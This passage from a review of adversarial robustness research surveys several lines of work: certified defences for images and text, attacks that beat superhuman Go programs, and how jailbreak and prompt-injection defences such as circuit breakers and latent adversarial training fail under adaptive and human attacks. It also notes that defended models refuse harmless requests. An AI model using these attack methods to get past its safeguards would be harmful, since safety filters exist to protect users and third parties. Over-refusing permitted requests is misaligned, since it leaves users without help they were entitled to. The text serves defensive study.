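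R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Suppose also that 99% of noisy copies get the label "panda" and 1% get "gibbon". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The share of noisy copies labeled "panda" can fall as an attacker moves the image away from the original. At a distance of 0.5, it is at least 91%. At a distance of 1, it could be as low as 63%, and at 1.16 it could reach 50%, where the guarantee ends.

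The protection this gives depends on how the attacker spreads the change across the image. A distance of 1.16 is more than enough to turn one value from black to white. But a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers only 1.16/√150,528 per value, or about 0.76/255. The usual ImageNet test allows changes of up to 4/255 per value, so the guarantee would have to cover a distance of about 6.1.

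Increasing the certified radius from 1.16 to 6.1 is difficult. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides the object. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. A more one-sided vote also increases the radius, but nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious lower estimate of pA. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius stays just below 4σ. Their best networks had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3.

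Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling. The certificate also doesn't prevent an attacker from making the vote so close that the classifier declines to answer.

A major advantage of the proof is that it uses only the votes and assumes nothing about the network, so it works for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares without knowing more about the network.

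### From pixels to tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens have no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so researchers have had to find other ways to define a small change.

One way is to verify a small classifier that works on numbers derived from the text. In a VNN-COMP problem set called safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to sort the sentence into one of two classes. One version detects when people ask whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verification tools then have to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording the designers didn't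 think of may fall outside the box.

A guarantee can also cover attacks that add up to a set number of tokens. Many automated jailbreaks append a string of odd-looking tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a certified defence against these attacks. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added no more tokens than the defence deletes, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence catches every such attack on a request that the filter would have flagged on its own.

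This guarantee is exact, but the answer it guarantees may be wrong. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". A person could reasonably consider the whole prompt harmless, but the defence has to reject it.

### How many changed words a certificate covers

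Chen and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to text to certify detectors, language models prompted to label requests as safe or unsafe. Their method replaces each token with a blank with probability β, and a second model tries to restore the text before the detector judges it. A variant uses random other tokens instead of blanks. The smoothed score is the share of noisy copies that the detector labels unsafe.

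Suppose an attacker changes d tokens of a harmful request. A noisy copy of the new prompt can match a noisy copy of the original only if blanks cover all d changed tokens, which happens with probability β^d. In the worst case, the detector misses all the other copies. If it flagged a share pA of the original's copies, it must still flag at least pA − (1 − β^d) of the new prompt's copies.

This bound shrinks quickly as more tokens change. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, even a detector that flagged every noisy copy of the original prompt has a guaranteed score of only 0.01. A text detector that required just over half the votes, as an image classifier does, would have no guarantee. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.000046, so the smoothed detector rejects a prompt if as few as about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe. They chose this figure by testing harmless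 prompts but did not check it on a separate set, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary use is unknown. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average certified radius fell to zero.

With the low threshold, they certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, using 50 harmful requests from a public collection called AdvBench. A detector based on Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B reached 1.54. In a separate setting meant to resemble suffix attacks, they left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged and added padding at the end. They then certified the Llama detector against an average of 6.41 changed tokens after the first ten. The proof covers replacements within a text of fixed length, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens.

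Each certificate used a million noisy copies of one prompt, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors. A developer using the detector in practice would need fewer copies, but still tens of thousands per prompt, because a smaller sample could easily miss a rate of one in 22,000.

More noise can increase the certified radius without making the detector more useful. In the suffix setting, the radius rises with β and becomes infinite at β = 1, because the noise then erases everything after the first ten tokens and an attacker's text there has no effect. The detector also can't react when the erased text makes the request harmless.

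### What attacks found

Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences directly. They gave the attacker a 20-token suffix and full knowledge of the defence. The attack replaced one token at a time and kept the changes that made the whole defended system more likely to give a compliant answer.

One defence was a filter that blocks prompts with improbable strings of words. On Llama-3-8B, it stopped every suffix the team had developed against the unprotected model. When they developed suffixes against the model and filter together, every one got through. Across three models and four defences without randomness, the refusal rate under the full attack was 0% in all but one case, where it was 2%. The team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of these answers may have been harmless. Even so, the result fits the pattern with image defences, which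 often fail once an attacker takes them into account.

Against defences that randomly alter the prompt, the same attack left refusal rates of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues think these figures overstate how robust the defences are. When they added "do not answer this question", which fits within twenty tokens, to a harmful request, their smoothed detector labelled the request safe. They conclude that the randomness hinders the attack's search, much as hidden gradients hindered attacks on image classifiers, and that the search misses many suffixes that would succeed. For these defences, there is a wide gap between the attacks known to succeed and those that anyone can prove will fail.

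### Why an arbitrary prompt has no radius

A certificate needs a set of inputs for which someone knows the right answer. For a photograph, the set can be all images within a small distance of the original, since a horse with slightly different pixels is usually still a horse. In the ACAS Xu proofs, engineers could define whole ranges of aircraft encounters in which "clear of conflict" would be wrong, so they didn't need an original input.

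The number of changed tokens is a much poorer guide to whether the right answer stays the same. A harmful request may depend on one word for the action and one for the target, and replacing both can make it innocent. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could change in each of their 50 requests before the request could lose its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, barely above the 2.02 that they certified. With GPT-4o restoring the blanked-out text, one detector reached a certified radius of 2.76. At that radius, the detector may be certified to keep calling a request unsafe after its harmful meaning has gone, so the increase isn't a useful improvement.

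Jailbreaks don't even have an original input to measure distance from. Image researchers require the attacker to stay close to an original picture because, as Rando and colleagues note, replacing a cat with a dog changes the right label and so isn't an interesting attack. With a jailbreak, a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker can invent a role-play, write thousands of words or start again from nothing. A certificate would have to cover every possible prompt, and it would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has. Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of language-model defences that rest on principled foundations.

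Defenders of certificates, including Chen and colleagues, reply that a bounded guarantee still rules out every attack within its threat model, however ingenious. Chen and colleagues also suggest certifying that a model will not begin its answer with "Sure", the opening that many automated attacks try to produce. Such a proof would stop all attacks that depend on that word, although an attacker could aim for a different opening.

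This reply is correct, but a guarantee's practical value depends on how many real attacks fall within the class it covers. A guarantee against two changed tokens covers little when a standard automated attack adds 20 and a person can rewrite the entire request. Chen and colleagues say their certificates don't cover insertions, deletions or attacks with very long prompts, and should complement red-teaming and monitoring, not replace them. Certificates are more useful where physical limits restrict the inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Developers of AI agents can get a different kind of guarantee by restricting what an agent may do.

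## Superhuman Go programs

Unlike language tasks, the board game Go has exact definitions of failure and of what an attacker may do. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A program fails when it loses, and an attacker, like any player, may only place a stone or pass. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful or a change to an input was small enough. The best programs also play far better than any person, so Go is a good test of whether a narrow task and great skill are enough to make a system robust.

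The way Go programs are trained was another reason to expect them to be robust. They learn mainly through self-play, in which a program plays against itself and so always faces an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. This resembles adversarial training, and idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether self-play had in practice produced such a strategy in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

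### Training an attacker

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search per move, measured in "visits", largely determines how well the program plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as good as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

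The team assumed that an attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. They trained an attacking program, starting from a random network, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary search programs assume that the opponent plays as they do. A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so the attacker's first opponent was an early version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the team moved it to a later version or let KataGo search more.

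The first successful attack got KataGo to end the game too early. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo used a scoring rule under which a few hopeless enemy stones can keep a large territory from counting unless its owner has captured them. The attacker left such stones on the board, KataGo passed before capturing them, and the attacker then passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

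So the researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, which shows that the repair had not created the new weakness. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

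The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It must therefore be winning by exploiting a specific error in KataGo's play. Training a stronger program to beat KataGo would not have shown such an error, because every Go program would lose to a perfect player.

### The circular group

The error concerns groups of stones that form a ring. According to the project site *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo could save its ring by capturing the stones inside, which an amateur would find easy, but it plays elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

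KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already noticed the weakness. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled that people first found it in about 2020 or 2021 and that the other programs he tested had it too. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to win games before their attack. Players and developers had used KataGo for years before a program trained to beat it showed how serious the flaw was.

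The attacking program transferred poorly, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played in training. Even those win rates are surprising for a program that loses to amateurs. People used its strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used the strategy against several more programs.

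In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match, but he received a two-stone head start in the games he won. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, experts had thought that even one win would be a good result for him. He won the deciding game through ordinary strong play, avoiding complicated fights and building up territory, rather than with a circular trap. Pelrine had given KataGo nine stones, though he faced an older version under different conditions. The gap between the two handicaps still shows that a program's normal strength is a poor guide to its worst mistakes.

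### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to repair the flaw. Every program has some opponent that could beat it, so they first defined a robust program as one that doesn't make losing blunders a person would avoid, takes a lot of compute to train an attacker against, and can correct its weaknesses by searching more.

KataGo's developers were already using the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the circular attack was under way, and they later added more positions that players had found. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, which brought its win rate back to 47% against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice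 as much of this training.

The second defence took nine rounds. In each round, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and through normal self-play in the rest, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They wanted to cover attacks that nobody had thought to write down.

The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

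New attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Type of new attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
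| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Win rates of 42% and 56% are close to the 50% that an exact copy of KataGo would score against it. But the attackers used only 600 visits per move against KataGo's 65,536, and they won because KataGo made mistakes that an amateur could avoid.

The last figure in the table seems to break the pattern of attacks that need little compute because the transformer had little training and the attacker's total includes the original attack, which the team reused. Adapting that attack took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Reuse also reduced the compute needed to attack the May 2024 network. Most of that attack's total had gone into earlier attackers, and adapting the latest of them took only about 290 processor-days.

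The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. This revived a dead group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's network receives the illegal moves as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

### Known attacks and new ones

Both kinds of adversarial training worked well against attacks the developers already had. The December 2023 network didn't lose to the original attacker. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, and it could still beat those from earlier rounds. The transformer had no such training, but the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

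The defenses gave some protection against new attacks, but it was weaker. The researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that new attacks took more computing power to find than the attack on the undefended KataGo. They were also less effective against search. The new circular attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% when the network used 4,096 visits to 27% when it used 65,536. The win rate of the separately trained attacker in the table fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

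The nine rounds also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The defended program lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well and being robust, since a perfect player would do both. The drop in strength must therefore come from the training method, much as Yang and colleagues argued about image classifiers.

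Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The rings differed in size and shape, and so did the stones inside them, but a person who understood one could handle the others. KataGo had trained on many examples without gaining that general understanding. Wang and colleagues examined an earlier network trained on attack positions and found that the training had mainly changed a few channels in one layer, roughly as breaking the ring would. Such a change can stop a known attack without teaching the network what all rings have in common.

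Go's exact rules made it easy to tell these partial gains from a complete repair. The rules give every finished game a correct result, but a program can learn only from games that have been played, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Self-play rarely produces large rings, so for years KataGo had little training in judging them correctly. Researchers can use the rules to recognise a loss, but the rules don't help them find the remaining games that the program would lose.

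### More search, opponents and training

More search helps KataGo find more of its mistakes, but it takes a lot of computation and does not fully make up for a network that evaluates rings incorrectly. When Wang and colleagues gave the undefended program a million visits per move, the attacker still won 82% of 50 games. At ten million visits, the attacker won 72%. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and is about 100 times more than ELF OpenGo used in games against professionals. The search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network rates a doomed ring as safe, many bad continuations look good.

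More varied opponents might address the cause more directly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strengths and habits has little reason to try strategies that neither side understands. Some game-playing systems train against a population of different opponents. Another method, which seeks a strategy that no opponent can exploit, has worked in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Neither research team tested these methods on Go, so it is plausible but unproven that they would help. The nine rounds were only a limited test of this idea, because every attacker used a circular group.

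Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks could eventually make a Go program fully robust, because defending against each known attack takes little computing power. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a game-playing system fails, without training an attacking network. If it worked on Go, it could supply many more examples for the same computing power. A program that generalised better would need fewer examples, but none of the tested defences produced such a program.

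Longer training has helped so far, but it has not made KataGo robust. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 network had received almost twice as much training as the original 2022 target, including 17 months with attack positions. It still lost most of its games to the new attacker at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo too expensive to exploit, but nobody has measured how much training that would require.

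In 2026 KataGo adopted a transformer design, which gives much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The earlier transformer's failure suggests that a change of design won't remove the circular weakness by itself, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against an attacker trained specifically to beat them. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

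## Training language models to refuse

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aimed to build a story-writing system that would not injure its characters even when people tried to make it do so. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. Redwood chose injuries because people recognise them fairly easily, even though nobody can define them exactly. Only a reader can decide whether a sentence describes an injury, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won. If adversarial training could remove this one behaviour almost completely, developers might be able to use it on others.

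### One forbidden behaviour

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth that introduced no physical injury. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each one contained an injury. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Redwood trained only the classifier against attacks, whereas the later projects described below trained the language model itself.

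The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages. The team then ran three rounds of attacks and retrained the classifier on the results each time:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand, trying to describe an injury while keeping the classifier's estimate below 5%.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the passages that had worked.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with an editing tool. It highlighted the words that affected the estimate most and suggested replacements, starting with those that would lower it furthest.

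The three rounds produced almost 19,000 training passages and made failures harder to find. With the editing tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67.

The failure rate on ordinary passages did not change. Of 100,033 new passages not written as attacks, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of this low failure rate to a strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. At that setting the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This is acceptable for a story generator because it can try again, and people judged the filtered stories to be about as good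 as unfiltered ones. An assistant that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

Redwood's researchers later said that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. After publishing the paper, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the editing tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it through.

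The researchers had made avoidable mistakes, so they did not see the project as proof that the approach can't work. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, in which the injury was only implied, and the small classifier had learned little from them. The researchers also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks, which would explain why it resisted similar attacks without making fewer mistakes elsewhere. Training KataGo on circular groups had much the same result.

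### From injuries to every harmful request

Developers of chat assistants want to stop their models from giving weapons instructions or helping with fraud, harassment and other harms. Their basic method is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. In the version used in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Training makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less so.

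Researchers often test refusal training on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests and automated attacks that includes a model to judge the answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to test the refusal-trained Llama-3-8B. The model complied with 12.4% of the requests when they were asked directly and with 91.2% under the most effective attack tested.

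One explanation is that refusal training leaves a model able to produce the content it has learned to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research that likens fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, to adding a thin wrapper around the model's existing abilities. An attacker would only need a prompt that gets past the wrapper.

Adversarial training is an obvious next step. The R2D2 method generates automated suffix attacks and trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite them. Zou and colleagues compared it with refusal training and with their own method, circuit breakers, on versions of the small open-weight model Mistral-7B. The figures are the share of harmful requests that each version complied with.

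| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training (R2D2) | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Average of nine attacks and direct requests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 worked very well against the suffixes it trained on but barely at all against prompts that another model had refined. Adversarially trained image classifiers have the same limitation. The R2D2 model scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.60 for the refusal-trained model, though the two also differed in other parts of their training.

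### Training on altered activations

Nobody can list every way of wording a harmful request. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by attacking the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to work better because activations represent a text more abstractly than its individual words. Activations also vary continuously, as pixels do, so a developer can change them in small steps by following a gradient.

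Let f(x) be the activations that a request x produces, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns activations into an answer. The simulated attacker looks for a change δ, limited in size, that makes a harmful answer h as likely as possible:

minimise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), h)

The loss L is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer. The developer then keeps that δ and adjusts the model's weights θ to make the refusal r likely in spite of it:

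minimise over θ: E [ L(g(f(x) + δ), r) ]

Sheshadri and colleagues used the same nested problem as Madry and colleagues, but their attacker changes activations instead of pixels. The attacker also uses projected gradient descent. They changed the activations at four layers of the model and used ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

They combined the method with a similar one that alters the numbers representing each input token. On Llama-3-8B, their most successful attack worked 48.8% of the time before training and 6.8% afterwards. The trained model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the training needed less than 1/700 as many model runs as R2D2.

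The size limit on δ is harder to interpret than a limit on pixel changes. Some allowed changes may not correspond to any prompt a person could write, and some real prompts may shift the activations by more than the limit. Good performance within the limit therefore doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the training covers.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also act on activations, but Zou and colleagues train them without simulating an attacker. They use one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless ones, and compare the activations a in the original model with the activations b in the model being trained:

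- For harmful text, the loss is max(0, cos(a, b)). The cosine is 1 when a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new activations away from the ones that used to produce harmful answers.
- For harmless text, the loss is the distance ‖a − b‖, so training keeps the activations as they were.

Training starts with all the weight on harmful text and ends with equal weight on harmful and harmless text. If the trained model starts to give a harmful answer, it should switch to a refusal or gibberish.

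Zou and colleagues argue that this works whatever the attack, because the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how someone obtained it. A developer would then need examples of harmful answers, which are easier to cover than all the prompts that might lead to them. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, average compliance across direct requests and nine attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the conversation score dropped only from 8.05 to 8.00. Cygnet, a version with additional controls on its activations, averaged 0.8% compliance and complied with no requests in nine of the ten tests.

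The argument fails if a model can give a harmful answer without the activations that usually go with it. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Bailey and colleagues found attacks that make models do this. They searched for harmful answers and harmless-looking activations at the same time, and bypassed leading defences that rely on activations.

### Later tests of the same models

A month after the circuit-breaker paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of its tests with three changes. The attack's success rate rose to 100% on both models, from 15.7% on the Mistral model and 9.6% on the Llama model. Two of the changes improved the search and together brought the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The third was to check up to 20 answers per request instead of one. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so Schwinn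 and Geisler consider it unrealistic for closed models and mainly relevant to open-weight ones.

Human attackers needed no such access. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to work through 240 HarmBench requests in ordinary conversations with four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. In the automated column, a request counts as answered if any of the automated attacks succeeded on it.

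| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, a form of refusal training | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while nearly 92% of the human successes took more than one. Up to three people also worked on each request, for as long as 30 minutes each, and the 0% for Cygnet comes from its developers' own tests. But a real attacker can also send more than one message, and the successful human attempts took only 13 to 17 minutes on average. The automated scores also put the defences in the wrong order, since Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but worse against people.

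Several testers complained that the defended models refused harmless requests or answered them with gibberish, a problem the developers had largely missed in their measurements. One tester said they would look for a different product. Sheshadri and colleagues measured their 99.8% compliance rate on harmless requests written by GPT-4, and long conversations with people may reveal problems that single questions don't.

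### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues extended this kind of testing to 12 defences, including three that train the model. They attacked the defences using gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. The team chose the automated method that seemed most promising for each defence, and checked all successful attacks by hand.

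| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the activations behind harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
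| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input distracts a model from a secret task | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The defences had done far better in earlier tests. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Data Sentinel had missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defence works, but an attack without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time. The defences were tested on different test sets, so the table can't be used to tell which is best.

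Drawing on image research, Nasr and colleagues argue that training a language model on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection against new ones. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks throughout has produced real robustness in image classifiers. Latent adversarial training does this on the model's activations, but Li and colleagues' testers still broke it on three-quarters of requests. Generating attacks during training is therefore not enough when those attacks differ from the ones people use.

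Robustness is also harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. A standard program such as AutoAttack can find most of an image classifier's mistakes, and does so better than any person could. On a selected set of language defences, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. A language-model defence that survives every automated attack may therefore still be easy for people to break, as Cygnet was.

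Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. This standard comes from cryptography and is demanding for a company that mainly wants to stop casual misuse. They accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. A defence that makes each attack take ten times as long also has some value, but a success rate measured with no limit on effort can't show it.

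### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these percentages depend on someone deciding which answers were harmful. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write this decision as a function Judge(R, P), where R is the model's answer and P is the original harmful request. The judge should not see the jailbreak prompt, which may look nothing like P. The function returns true if R fulfills P, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts for which it returns true.

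The formula is exact, but "harmful" still has no formal definition. An answer might give half the steps, get an important one wrong, or repeat what any encyclopedia says. Researchers usually have another language model judge these answers, and its mistakes can be large. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge automated attacks, it caught every answer in their sample that people considered harmful, but it also often accepted partial answers and harmful text unrelated to the request. On the human testers' conversations, it rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved.

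False alarms matter most for strong defences. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 times in 1,000, and the judge also marks 5% of the 990 failures as successes. The judge will count about 60 successes, six times the true number. Sheshadri and colleagues think that, for some of their results, more than half of the attacks marked as successful may have been failures. Their model may be more robust against those attacks than they reported.

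Automated attacks can exploit weak scoring because the judge is itself a model that an adversarial example can fool. A search that keeps whatever scores well may find text that tricks the judge without giving any harmful help. Defences can exploit weak scoring too, since a model that answers everything with safe but useless text would get a perfect score for robustness. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys measured attacks only by their success rate, which doesn't reflect how much effort an attack needs or whether it works again.

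### How much ability survives a jailbreak

An answer can comply with a request and still be wrong. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse ordinary questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbreaking them. They define the tax as the fraction of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (accuracy without the refusals − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without the refusals

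A model that normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 25%. The measure counts only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't raise the tax. In the worst case measured, accuracy on maths fell by 92%. Results like this suggested that a jailbroken model might be too impaired to help with anything difficult, which would give developers some protection even when refusal training failed.

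That protection is disappearing in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models made by Anthropic, their employer. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. With the strongest attack, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

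The 92% and the 2% are both extremes, and they come from different models, attacks and questions. Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Comparing the models within their study is more informative. Most of their jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and the smaller models often failed because they couldn't decode it. More capable models could, so the same jailbreaks reduced their ability less.

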